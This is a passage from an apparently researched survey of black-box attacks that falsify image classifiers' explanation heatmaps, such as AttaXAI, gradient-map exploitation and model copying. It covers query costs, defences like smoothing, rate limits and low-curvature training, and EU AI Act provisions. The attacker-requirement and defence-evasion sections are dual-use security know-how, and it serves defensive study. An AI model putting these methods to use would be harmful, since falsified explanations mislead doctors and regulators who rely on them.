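Baia and colleagues needed access only to the model's final output, which includes the written explanation. A company that offers such a model can't withhold the explanation without removing the feature users came for. It could, however, leave a heatmap out of replies to programs and still show it to a doctor on a screen.

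## What the attacker must be able to see and do

In their abstract, Tamam and colleagues write that AttaXAI only requires access to a classifier's logits and to the explanation map, and they call these assumptions weak. But the attack also depends on the form in which the scores and maps arrive, and on how many images the attacker can submit. In the experiments, all of these conditions held:

- The system returns the map as numbers, at full resolution, with every query.
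- It returns scores for all classes.
- It always explains the same class.
- It returns the same map every time it receives the same image.
- It processes the image as submitted, with little rounding or other alteration.
- It answers tens of thousands of queries about nearly identical images.
- It also returns a map for the target image.

Tamam and colleagues consider it realistic for a system to return scores and a map with every query, because explanations are already part of real applications, and they cite three reviews of explainable AI in medicine. But a hospital can show its doctors heatmaps without letting outsiders request them. Oksuz and colleagues recommend stating separately who submits the query, whose data it concerns and who the attacker is. Someone who tampers with a scan on its way to the hospital may never see the doctor's heatmap.

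### The explanation map

Many systems show the map as a coloured picture. An attacker who knows the colour scale can turn each colour back into a number. If the colours lie over the photograph, they can subtract the photograph, which they already have. They lose precision, because an ordinary picture has only 256 levels of brightness.

That loss is usually small. If an ImageNet map has exponentially distributed scores and its brightest pixel scores about 11 times the average, one level of brightness is about 4% of the average score, and rounding adds a typical error of about 1%. AttaXAI's map errors on ImageNet were larger than the average score, so the rounding would hardly matter. But if one pixel scored 1,000 times the average, each level would be worth about four times the average, and most of the map would round to zero.

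A smaller explanation map gives the attacker less information but also fewer values to match. If the system shrinks every map to 14 × 14 cells, the attacker only has to match 196 averages, and people reading the map see no finer detail.

A list of top features is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the system lists the five most important of 50 image patches, without scores, and the attacker wants it to list five others. The number of target patches on the list is a whole number from 0 to 5. Most small changes to the image leave it at 0, so nearly all candidates tie and the estimated gradient is zero. The attacker needs larger changes, or many more queries per candidate.

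If the system returns no map at all, AttaXAI can't compute the map error that its search tries to reduce. But an attacker can sometimes reconstruct a hidden map. LIME and KernelSHAP need only the model's scores, so someone who can query the scores and knows the explanation method's settings can run the method themselves. Oksuz and colleagues describe privacy attacks that use explanations the attacker has derived and that still work after the operator switches off the explanation service. An evolution strategy needs many maps, though, so reconstructing them takes a lot of queries. If LIME masks 1,000 copies of an image to make one map, 50,000 maps take 50 million queries.

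### Scores and the explained class

The attacker can use class probabilities instead of logits, because the logarithms of the probabilities equal the logits up to a constant shared by all classes.

Rounded scores hide small changes in the output. If the system reports whole percentages, a shift of 0.3 percentage points usually won't show, so the search can't correct it. Anyone else reading the rounded scores will miss the shift too, and it matters only if somebody compares the unrounded values, for example in the operator's logs.

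The same applies when the system returns only the top five classes. The attacker can hold those five scores steady and ignore the rest. With a label and a map but no scores, the attacker could minimise the map error and reject any step that changes the label. This would meet the weaker condition that Ghorbani and colleagues used, that the label stays the same, but not the strict condition that all outputs stay nearly the same. Missing scores therefore hinder an attack on explanations less than a missing map does.

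AttaXAI always uses the map for the original label, but a public system will more likely return the map for whichever class ranks first. This makes no difference when the classifier labels a photograph "dog" with 95% confidence. If "dog" leads "wolf" by one percentage point, the classifier will label some candidates "wolf", and the system will return the map for that class. The attacker can recognise these replies by their label and discard them, but each one wastes a query.

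### Repeatable answers and unaltered inputs

LIME's random masking adds noise to the difference between the two losses in a mirrored pair. If this noise changes the difference as much as the attacker's own variations do, the attacker needs about twice as many pairs to estimate a direction as accurately as without the noise. If the noise has three times as large an effect, the attacker needs about ten times as many pairs. Reusing the same random masks removes this noise for both the system's users and the attacker.

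Rounding the input can erase the small changes that distinguish the candidates. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) used NES to change a classifier's predictions, with σ = 0.001 on pixel values between 0 and 1. An ordinary image file stores those values in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. If an attacker had to save each candidate as such a file, about 95% of the pixel values would round back to their original values. A larger σ solves this but makes each candidate differ more from the image at the centre.

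Resizing has a similar effect. When a service shrinks a large photograph to a tenth of its width and height, it averages about 100 pixels into one, which reduces independent noise in those pixels to about a tenth of its original amplitude. An attacker who knows the network's input size can avoid this by submitting images at that size.

Random transformations are much harder to deal with. In an earlier version of the paper, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), the same group made ten images that had to keep a chosen wrong label after a random rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction. The attack averaged 3.78 million queries per image, compared with 24,780 without the rotations, even though it allowed pixel changes twice as large.

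### Many queries and a target map

An operator may notice tens of thousands of similar images and cut the attacker off. The attacker would still have the best image found so far, so stopping AttaXAI after 10,000 queries would reduce the quality of the result but not prevent the attack entirely. Each altered image takes 50,000 queries, so a hundred would take five million.

The attacker can get a target map with a single query. If they can't make that query, or want a map that no photograph produces, they have to draw the target or compute it on a surrogate. The target must then match the system's format. For example, if the system scales every map so that its largest score is one, a target whose scores sum to one has to be rescaled. The real system also might never produce the surrogate's map for an image close to the original.

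### What a Gradient map gives away

With the Gradient method, each query returns ∂f_k/∂x, the exact derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel. An attacker who wants to change the label could use the returned map to lower that score. One query gives the exact gradient, whereas NES gets only a very rough estimate from 100 queries. Oksuz and colleagues point out that "black-box" understates this kind of access, while "white-box" would wrongly imply that the attacker has the weights.

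An attack on the explanation needs the derivative of the map itself, but two more maps are enough to estimate it. Let v = g(x_adv) − g(x_target), the difference between the current map and the target. The gradient of the map error is 2Hv, where H is the Hessian, and

Hv ≈ [g(x_adv + tv) − g(x_adv − tv)] / (2t)

Here t sets how far apart the two extra images are. In a ReLU network, t must be large enough for the images to lie on different sides of a corner.

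For example, in the two-unit network, the map at (0.700, 0.714) is (0.71, 0.71) and the target is (1.41, 0), so v is (−0.71, 0.71). With t = 0.02, the attacker submits (0.686, 0.728) and (0.714, 0.700) and gets back the maps (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, 0). The formula then gives about (−17.7, 17.7), so to lower the loss the attacker should raise the first input and lower the second, which leads straight to the corner.

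Each step takes three queries, including one for the current map, instead of the 50 or 100 in an AttaXAI generation. The attacker can also keep the explained class's score nearly constant by removing the part of the step that lies along the Gradient map. Tamam and colleagues didn't try this, so its performance on a large network is unknown. It also requires signed maps with a separate value for each colour channel. AttaXAI's maps have one score per pixel, which loses part of the derivative.

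Gradient maps can also help an attacker copy the model. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues prove this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018). Their algorithm uses binary search along a random line through the input space to find a point where a unit switches and the gradient changes. The difference between the gradients on the two sides is the weight vector of that unit, apart from its sign. In the two-unit network, subtracting (0.71, 0.71) from (1.41, 0) gives (0.71, −0.71), the second unit's weights.

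The algorithm repeats this for every unit and then solves a set of linear equations to find the signs. The number of queries grows only slightly faster than the number of hidden units and doesn't depend on the number of inputs. The proof assumes that no unit's weight vector is a combination of the others.

For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original. On MNIST, a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only predictions. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of network took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 prediction queries. Averaging the gradients over noisy versions of the image, a popular way to make maps look cleaner, made almost no difference.

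An attacker with a good copy of the model could replace the copy's ReLUs with softplus and run the gradient attack on it, which would restore most of the advantages of white-box access. But larger networks are harder to copy. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold, and they helped very little when the copy was a ResNet-18 and the original a VGG11. Milli and colleagues measured the copies' accuracy but didn't measure whether their explanation maps matched the original's, which an attack on explanations would need.

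The attacker also needs suitable images, though Oksuz and colleagues report an attack by Miura and colleagues that starts without any. That attack used gradient explanations and took 2.5 million queries to train a copy of the target model that was 81% accurate on CIFAR-10. A comparable attack without gradient explanations took 20 million. The 2.5 million queries are 50 times AttaXAI's budget, although the attacker could reuse the copy for any number of images.

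### How NES copes with less information

In a 2018 paper, Ilyas and colleagues tested how much worse the search performs when the system returns less information. They tried to make Inception-v3 assign ImageNet images to randomly chosen wrong classes without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05. The table gives their results.

| What the classifier returned | Success rate | Median queries |
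|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The experiments used 1,000 images for the first two settings and 100 for the third. The 2017 version reports the same success rate when the attacker sees all scores, with a mean of 24,780 queries. That mean is about twice the median in the table, which suggests that a few difficult images took very many queries. When the attacker saw only the top ten scores, the mean was 104,342.

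When the system returns only the top label and its score, the attacker can't see the wrong class's score unless that class ranks first. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start with a photograph of the wrong class. They move it towards the original image in stages, using NES after each stage to raise the wrong class's score again. For example, a picture of a dog gradually turns into a picture of skiers that the classifier still labels "dog".

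An attacker who sees only labels needs a substitute for the score. The attacker tests each candidate 50 times, with different small random changes each time, and counts how often it still gets the wrong label. A candidate that keeps the label in 45 of 50 trials is probably further from the boundary than one that keeps it in 30. This takes 50 queries per candidate instead of one, which accounts for nearly all of the increase from about 50,000 queries to 2.7 million.

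An attacker who gets only a list of top features could borrow both ideas. If the target image has the same label as the original, they could start from the target image and move towards the original while keeping the list the same. They could also test each candidate 50 times to measure how stable the list is. If the search otherwise took as long as AttaXAI's, it would need 2.5 million queries. If the target image has a different label, as the cat photograph does in the attack on the dog photograph, the attacker can't start there because the prediction must stay the same.

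These results don't show that NES would work equally well in attacks on explanations. An attacker can change a prediction by raising one score above the others, but to reproduce an explanation map they have to match tens of thousands of scores without changing the prediction. A label attack also has an obvious point of success, which AttaXAI lacks.

### What evolution strategies reach with labels alone

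Newer label-only attacks use CMA-ES and take far fewer queries, but most of them have the easier goal of causing any wrong label. In *EvolBA*, Tajima and Ono (2024) use the Sep-CMA-ES version. Their search moves along the boundary between the right label and the wrong ones, then uses binary search to get closer to the original image. To get a misclassified starting image, they replace the original's fine detail with that of a fractal. They report smaller changes than earlier methods on images that were difficult for those methods.

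*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) describes DACES, an attack that searches over a coarse colour grid and enlarges it to the size of the image. A 16 × 16 grid, for example, has only 768 numbers. DACES also saves queries by not testing every candidate, which allowed 80% more generations with the same number of queries. At first it submits only the candidate closest to the original image. Once that candidate gets the right label, it submits about the best 30%, and it submits the whole population only when the search is close to the boundary.

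Duwe and colleagues gave each attack 30,000 queries per image. On seven ImageNet networks, DACES had the best average result of the attacks they compared, measured by the size of the change to the image over the whole search. They also claim in the abstract that it had the best average on CIFAR-100, but DACES came third in their results, behind two non-evolutionary attacks. The 100% success rate they report means little unless the changes are small, because enough noise will eventually make a classifier mislabel almost any image.

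The smallest change that any of the attacks found for each ImageNet image had an average length of 1.44 with DACES included and 2.26 without it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a length of 1.44 means a typical change of about one step out of 255 in a 224 × 224 image. AttaXAI's typical change was about 10 or 46 steps, depending on how one reads its pixel scale. Changing a label arbitrarily can therefore take a much smaller change than AttaXAI made to reproduce a map.

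Neither EvolBA nor DACES measures what happens to the explanation, and labels alone can't steer it.

### Access needed by each attack

The table ranks the kinds of access from most to least and shows which attacks work with each.

| What the attacker has | Attacks | What the attacks do |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, and the explanation method's code and settings | Gradient attacks | Disrupt the map or reproduce a target map |
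| The output and a map with every query | AttaXAI | Reproduces a target map |
| The output and a map with every query | Circle attack; Sep-CMA-ES attack | Change coarse maps |
| The answer and a written explanation | Attack on image activity prediction | Makes the answer and the explanation disagree |
| Scores, and a map for another image | Single-step blending | Disrupts the map |
| Scores, no map | QuScore, with a surrogate | Changes the label and tries to keep the explanation |
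| Labels only | DBAA | Changes the label and tries to keep the explanation |
| Labels only | EvolBA, DACES | Change the label; effect on explanations untested |
| No replies | Transfer from a surrogate | Changes the label in some cases; the map is uncertain |

Single-step blending needs less from the map than its place in the table suggests, because Pesce and colleagues use only the positions of the highest-scoring entries, not their values. A coloured heatmap might therefore be enough, although it would usually identify pixels and not individual colour channels. AttaXAI is the only attack in the table that reproduces a complete target map without using the weights or changing the prediction. It also has the most demanding requirements of the black-box attacks.

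### Comparing the costs

The gradient attack by Dombrowski and colleagues took 1,500 iterations for most explanation methods. AttaXAI's 50,000 queries are about 33 times as many evaluations. The difference in computation is smaller, because each gradient iteration also differentiates the explanation map, which involves second derivatives. If an iteration therefore takes two or three times as much computation as a query, AttaXAI uses about 11 to 17 times as much in total.

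The attacker may care more about time. At one query per second, 50,000 queries take 13.9 hours. An attacker who stopped at 25,000, where many runs had levelled off, would need half that time. If the service accepted a generation of 50 queries at once and answered them within a second, the full attack would take about 17 minutes. The 2.7 million queries of the label-only NES attack would take 31 days at one per second.

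Queries are faster on the attacker's own hardware. Duwe and colleagues ran DACES on a modern graphics processor in 25 seconds per ImageNet image, or about 1,200 queries per second. An attacker without the weights may still be able to query quickly if the model runs inside a device they own. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of someone who takes a self-driving car apart, feeds in their own signals and measures what comes out.

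Money is a minor obstacle at Clarifai's 2018 prices. The image service charged from $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so 50,000 queries would have cost about $114, and 2.7 million about $6,500. A service that also computes explanations would probably charge more, because one request can require many evaluations of the model. If each LIME map uses 1,000 masked copies of the image, 50,000 requests require 50 million evaluations on the operator's servers. Oksuz and colleagues recommend that researchers state whether they count requests or evaluations, since the attacker sees only the requests.

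### Tests on live services

Attacks on predictions have worked against commercial systems. Ilyas and colleagues made Google Cloud Vision label a picture of skiers as a dog, although the service returned only a list of labels, which varied in length, with confidence scores that weren't probabilities. They show this for one image, and *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that it took about 20,000 queries. The attack in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) removed the service's top three labels for 70% of 50 images after 5,000 queries. The attack in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 surrogate models and changed the top label for 91 of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries each.

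There seems to be no published test of an attack that manipulates the explanations of a live service, although one may exist. Pesce et al. and Tamam et al. both computed their maps with the Captum library. Milli et al. described the service in their scenario, which returns gradient maps on request, as hypothetical.

The closest evidence comes from research on privacy. Oksuz and colleagues describe how Luo and colleagues used explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM to reconstruct other people's records. They submitted their own records, learned how the returned Shapley values depended on the inputs, and applied this to other people's explanation reports. So commercial services have returned numerical explanations to outside users, at least for tabular data. But Luo and colleagues didn't try to change the explanations.

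## Defences, and which of them hold against a query-only attacker

An operator can defend explanations by changing how the system computes its maps, by training the model differently, or by restricting what users can submit and see. Most published defences target attackers who use gradients, so they may not stop an evolution strategy.

A defence that only makes the explanation map hard to differentiate won't stop an evolution strategy, because the strategy only compares the losses of whole images. For example, plain gradient descent stalls on the Gradient maps of ordinary ReLU networks, but Tamam and colleagues could attack them without any smoothing. Ensuring that similar images have similar maps works against both gradient-based and query-only attackers, because there may then be no slightly altered image that has the target map.

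### Smoothing the explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) propose β-smoothing, which computes the explanation on a copy of the classifier with softplus functions in place of ReLUs. The original classifier still makes the prediction. The gradient attack also uses a softplus copy, but the attacker raises β to 100 to stay close to the original network, while the defender sets it to about 1 to smooth out the ReLUs' corners.

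In the earlier two-unit network, moving from (0.700, 0.714) to (0.707, 0.700) changed the map from (0.71, 0.71) to (1.41, 0). With β = 1, the two maps are (0.87, 0.17) and (0.87, 0.16), so the same step barely changes the map. But the smoothed map also describes the ReLU network poorly, because in that network the second input affects the output as much as the first at one point and not at all at the other. Rieger and Hansen (2020) object in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* that using one network to classify and another to explain defeats the purpose of the explanation.

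SmoothGrad leaves the network alone. It adds random noise to the image several times, computes a map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps. Theorem 2 of Dombrowski and colleagues connects this to β-smoothing for a network with a single unit, g(x) = max(0, w·x):

E[∇g(x − ε)] = ∇g_{β/‖w‖}(x)

Here g is the network, as in their paper. The left side is its Gradient map averaged over noise ε. The right side is the map of the same unit with a softplus function, whose β is divided by the length of w. The noise has the density

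p_β(ε) = β / (exp(βε/2) + exp(−βε/2))²

which is a bell curve much like a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 1.8/β.

For example, let w have length 1 and let w·x = −0.1, so the unit is off and its Gradient map is zero. With β = 10, the noise turns the unit on in 27% of the copies. The map is w in those copies and zero in the rest, so the average is 0.27w. The softplus unit has a slope of 0.27 at the same point, so its map is also 0.27w.

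The proof of the theorem derives the noise distribution that turns a ReLU into a softplus function on average. Differentiating that average twice shows that the density of the noise must equal the second derivative of softplus, which is p_β. Only the noise along w affects the unit. The proof draws noise independently for each pixel and assumes that its component along w has the same density. This isn't generally true, so the equality is only approximate for most images. The paper gives no proof for deeper networks, but reports that the two methods produced similar-looking maps.

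The first test of β-smoothing and SmoothGrad used images that already had false explanations. Lowering β restored the original map for every explanation method tested, and SmoothGrad did the same as the noise increased. But these images were made to fool the unsmoothed map, and an attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map instead.

In 100 targeted attacks on the smoothed maps, the results were further from their targets than in attacks on the unsmoothed maps, and the changes to the images were about as large or larger. Most of the attacks on β-smoothed maps ran for 500 iterations or fewer, compared with 1,500 on the unsmoothed ones, so longer attacks might have done better. However, the attacks on SmoothGrad ran for the full 1,500 and had similar results. β-smoothing also takes much less compute than SmoothGrad, since it needs one forward and one backward pass, while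 SmoothGrad usually needs 10 to 50.

All these attacks used gradients. Smoothing might make it easier for an evolution strategy to find a search direction, because small changes to the image produce small changes in the explanation map instead of none. But smoothing also limits how much the map can change near the original image, and an evolution strategy can't exceed that limit.

### Averaging several explanation methods

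Rieger and Hansen average the maps from the Gradient method, Guided Backpropagation and LRP, after scaling each map to sum to one. An attacker who changes only one map moves the average by a third as much as that map changes.

In their main test, on VGG16, the attacker knew the exact mixture and used gradients to attack the average directly. They scored each attack by how much closer it moved the map to its target. This is fairer than the raw squared error that Tamam and colleagues used, because some methods produce similar maps for any two images. Over 100 images, the averaged map resisted the attack better than any of its three components or Integrated Gradients.

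They also argue that averaging makes explanations more accurate. If a true explanation exists, the average squared error of the individual methods equals the squared error of the combined map plus the spread between the methods. The combined map's error is therefore never higher than the methods' average error, though the best single method may still be more accurate. For example, if a pixel's true score is 1 and three methods give it 1, 3 and 5, the combined score is 3, with a squared error of 4. The methods' own squared errors are 0, 4 and 16, which average 6.7.

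Rieger and Hansen found that images made to fool Guided Backpropagation often failed to fool LRP, so a defender could keep the explanation method secret. That would hinder a gradient attacker, who needs the method's code, but not someone running AttaXAI, who only needs the maps it returns. Choosing a method at random for each query would hinder AttaXAI more, because the attacker would need an image that fools all the methods.

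### Training a model whose maps change slowly

Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) change the network itself, so the same network classifies and explains. Their bound limits the change in the Gradient map to the largest size of the Hessian times the length of a path between the two images. The path can be a straight line, so the bound depends on how far apart the images are, not on how the attacker found the second one. Halving the Hessian's largest size doubles the guaranteed minimum distance the attacker must move the image to change the map by a given amount.

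This may hinder an evolution strategy more than a gradient attack. Most of the evolution strategy's movement is random, so moving further in the useful direction also adds more noise to the image.

One defence reduces the size of the Hessian by training with softplus functions, using weight decay (which penalises large weights), and adding the Hessian's size to the training loss. It estimates that size with random vectors, because calculating it exactly takes too much computation for images. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) compares several such defences and uses the exact Hessian only on three tabular datasets.

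Halving all the logits halves both the Hessian and the map, but the heatmap looks the same after rescaling, so a small Hessian isn't enough by itself. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) solves this by dividing the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient. It also criticises Hessian penalties for reducing curvature only around individual points, and limits curvature layer by layer instead. It reports more robust gradients with no loss of training accuracy.

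Dombrowski and colleagues trained their networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the explanation maps before and after adding Gaussian noise to the images. The table gives the average correlation for noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range.

| Explanation method | Ordinary network | Network with all three defences |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
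| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Moderate settings had little effect on accuracy, and some weight decay improved it, but strong settings reduced it. The paper calls the noisy images "adversarially perturbed", but the noise is random, whereas an attacker searches for the direction that changes the map most. The argument that the defence works against attackers therefore rests more on the bound than on these correlations.

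Baniecki and Biecek also describe certified explanations, which guarantee that no altered input within a given set has a manipulated explanation. The guarantee would also cover AttaXAI if its altered images fall within that set, but they might not, because AttaXAI makes fairly large changes to pixel values.

### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training looks for the small change to each training image that most increases the classification error, then trains the network on the altered image. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) combines this with feature-map smoothing, which blurs the feature maps near the start of the network, mixes the blurred channels, and adds the result to the original feature maps.

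They use Relative Output Stability, a score that measures how much the explanation changes relative to the model's outputs. Lower scores are better. The score is relevant to attacks on explanations because these attacks have to change the map while keeping the outputs nearly constant. The table gives the results for Gradient maps on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easy ImageNet classes).

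| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, stability score | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, stability score | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette, stability score | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

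Smoothing partly offsets the harm adversarial training does to the stability score, but ordinary training still has the best score on all three datasets. On ImageNette, a mean or median filter does better than the Gaussian blur, with scores of 2.52 and 2.55. The loss of accuracy is large for the protection gained, especially on ImageNette, where the adversarially trained network still classified only 12.2% of images correctly under attacks on its predictions.

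The defence makes maps more stable under Gaussian noise. In a study with 65 graduate students, 58% found the maps from the smoothed network the most comprehensible, compared with 27% for adversarial training alone and 15% for ordinary training. Some participants described the maps from adversarial training alone as sharper but incomplete. But Bhusal and colleagues didn't test any attack on the maps themselves. If an attack succeeds, a clearer map could make the false explanation more convincing.

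### Medical images under compression and attack

*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, shows a clear difference between random noise and an attack. They tested ten explanation methods and eight networks on skin photographs, chest X-rays and retinal scans. They compressed the images as JPEGs, lowered their contrast and added speckle noise. They also ran a gradient attack that tried to lower the scores of the most important pixels while keeping the label the same and changing each pixel value by at most 2/255.

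The table gives the average structural similarity between the maps for skin photographs before and after each change. A value of 1 means the maps are identical.

| Network and method | Attack | Lower contrast | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| ConvNeXt, SmoothGrad | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
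| ConvNeXt, Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| ConvNeXt, Grad-CAM++ | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, was the most robust method on ResNet-50 to reduced image contrast but was less robust than SmoothGrad under attack. A defence that passes a test with ordinary image distortions may therefore fail against an attacker. JPEG compression lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 91% to 77%, so some of its maps changed because the model's prediction changed.

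SmoothGrad's similarity is almost the same in all three columns. Its own random noise may cause much of the difference, and comparing two runs on the same unaltered image would show how much.

The attack may also have been too weak on some networks. Earlier gradient attacks replaced ReLUs with softplus functions, but Repetto and colleagues don't mention doing so. Their results fit this explanation. They also measured agreement between important regions, with 1 again meaning a perfect match. For Gradient maps of skin photographs under attack, the score was between 0.70 and 0.75 on the three ReLU networks but 0.49 on ConvNeXt, which has smooth activation functions. When they lowered the contrast, all four networks scored about 0.8.

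If that is the reason, the Gradient maps of the ReLU networks looked robust only because the attack couldn't differentiate them, and an evolution strategy could do more damage. The same problem could make SmoothGrad look more robust than it is on those networks. But it also did well on ConvNeXt, where the gradients don't vanish, so its advantage over Grad-CAM there is more convincing.

A defender can test a defence with a search that doesn't use gradients. *SAFARI* (2022) presents a genetic algorithm that looks for the largest change in the explanation while the classifier still gives the right answer. If a defence stops gradient attacks but fails this test, it only hides the gradient, and the explanation can still be manipulated.

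### Limiting queries and replies

An operator who can't retrain the model can still place limits on the interface. None of the experiments above tests such limits against an attack on explanations, so the closest evidence comes from attacks on predictions and from the number of queries each attack needs.

With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, AttaXAI's 50,000 queries would take 50 days, or one day for someone with 50 accounts. The limit would hardly affect single-step blending, which can take fewer than 100 queries, and it wouldn't stop someone who builds the altered image on a surrogate model and submits it once.

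An operator could detect similar queries even if they came from different accounts. Suppose AttaXAI uses σ = 0.1 on pixel values between 0 and 1. Two candidates from the same generation then typically differ by 0.14 at each pixel. Averaging over blocks of 16 × 16 pixels shrinks the difference to about 0.009, so the operator could recognise them by comparing thumbnails. But this check could also flag neighbouring slices of a scan, frames of an ultrasound video, or the queries of an honest auditor testing whether small changes alter the explanation, because these also look alike.

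Rounding the map's scores creates steps in the loss, as in the earlier staircase example, but an evolution strategy can cross them with a larger σ. Very coarse rounding would be a more effective defence because many candidates would return the same map, but it would also remove detail that readers might need.

Random noise makes each query less informative, but the attacker can average it out, while the doctor sees only one map with all its noise. Averaging 100 replies to the same image reduces independent noise to a tenth. If the system always adds the same noise to the same image, repeating the query doesn't help. But slightly different images still get different noise, and an evolution strategy already averages over many such images.

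Randomly transforming the input can greatly increase the number of queries an attacker needs. When Ilyas and colleagues required a wrong label to persist under random rotations, their NES attack needed about 150 times as many queries. That attack targeted predictions, and it might be even harder to produce an explanation map that matches a target under every rotation.

### Coarser maps and their usefulness

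A map of 14 × 14 cells is too coarse to show a detailed false explanation, but it can still highlight the wrong part of the image. The Grad-CAM results on medical images suggest that hiding small changes doesn't make coarse maps safe, although other differences between the methods may also explain those results.

Readers also lose detail. On a chest X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each cell would cover 2.5 centimetres, so a one-centimetre nodule could fit inside a single cell. The map might be enough to check that the model relied on the lung and not on a label in the corner, but it wouldn't help a doctor decide which of two neighbouring spots mattered.

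Reducing the map's resolution makes more sense when readers only need to know the general region. When they need the exact location, smoothing or a lower-curvature model is better, as long as the resulting maps still describe the model accurately. Showing the full map only to authorised staff keeps all the detail and prevents AttaXAI from getting the maps it needs, but outsiders then have no explanation to check.

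### Tests against AttaXAI and the circle attack

None of the defence experiments described here used AttaXAI or the circle attack by Williams and colleagues. The smoothing and averaging experiments from 2019 and 2020 came before both attacks. Repetto and colleagues cited AttaXAI but ran a gradient attack, and Bhusal and colleagues tested the stability of their maps with Gaussian noise.

Baniecki and Biecek's survey lists 21 works on defences but matches none of them with AttaXAI. It names at most two attacks for each defence and predates the circle attack, so a direct test may exist elsewhere. Such a test would need to compare the false explanations at equal levels of visible change and give the attacker enough queries to average out any noise. With a fixed budget of 50,000 queries, a defence that only slows the search could look like one that stops it.

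## What is at stake where explanations are required or relied on

Few laws require an explanation map. Laws that require an explanation of an AI decision usually call for reasons in words, which the person affected can understand and dispute. Maps matter more where professionals choose to rely on them, as doctors may with heatmaps on scans, or where a company shows them to a regulator as evidence that its model is fair. The people with a motive to falsify the explanation differ between these settings, and most of them either can't run an evolution strategy or don't need one.

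### What the EU's AI Act requires

Apart from its bans, the AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider, and the bank or hospital that uses it the deployer.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must describe any ability to provide information that helps explain the output, but only "where applicable". A system without heatmaps could therefore comply if deployers can interpret its output another way.

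According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. A heatmap is such a tool, though the article doesn't require one. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A false heatmap could make that bias worse, because it would seem to confirm the output that the doctor is supposed to check.

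Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The article lists adversarial examples among these attacks, but defines them as inputs designed to make the model "make a mistake". AttaXAI's images don't fit this definition well, since the classifier gives the same answer as before and only the explanation map is false. The general duty could still cover them if a court counts the map as one of the system's outputs. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the article as requiring resilience against performance disruptions, and an attack that leaves accuracy unchanged may not count as such a disruption. The phrase "third parties" also excludes the provider, who can falsify an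 explanation most easily.

Article 86 is the only article of the EU AI Act that gives the affected person a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could meet this duty with a letter. The article doesn't cover most diagnostic imaging tools, because they count as high-risk as medical devices and not under Annex III.

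### The dates after the July 2026 amendment

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of these duties a few days before they were due to start. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13, 14 and 15, now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that credit assessment belongs to the first group. Recital 40 of the law as published in the Official Journal, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

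The Omnibus did not change the starting date for Article 86. The article is in Chapter IX, so it still applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social ministry, gave the same date before the Omnibus.

People may still find the right to an explanation hard to use. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed to December 2027. Until then, a bank could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk.

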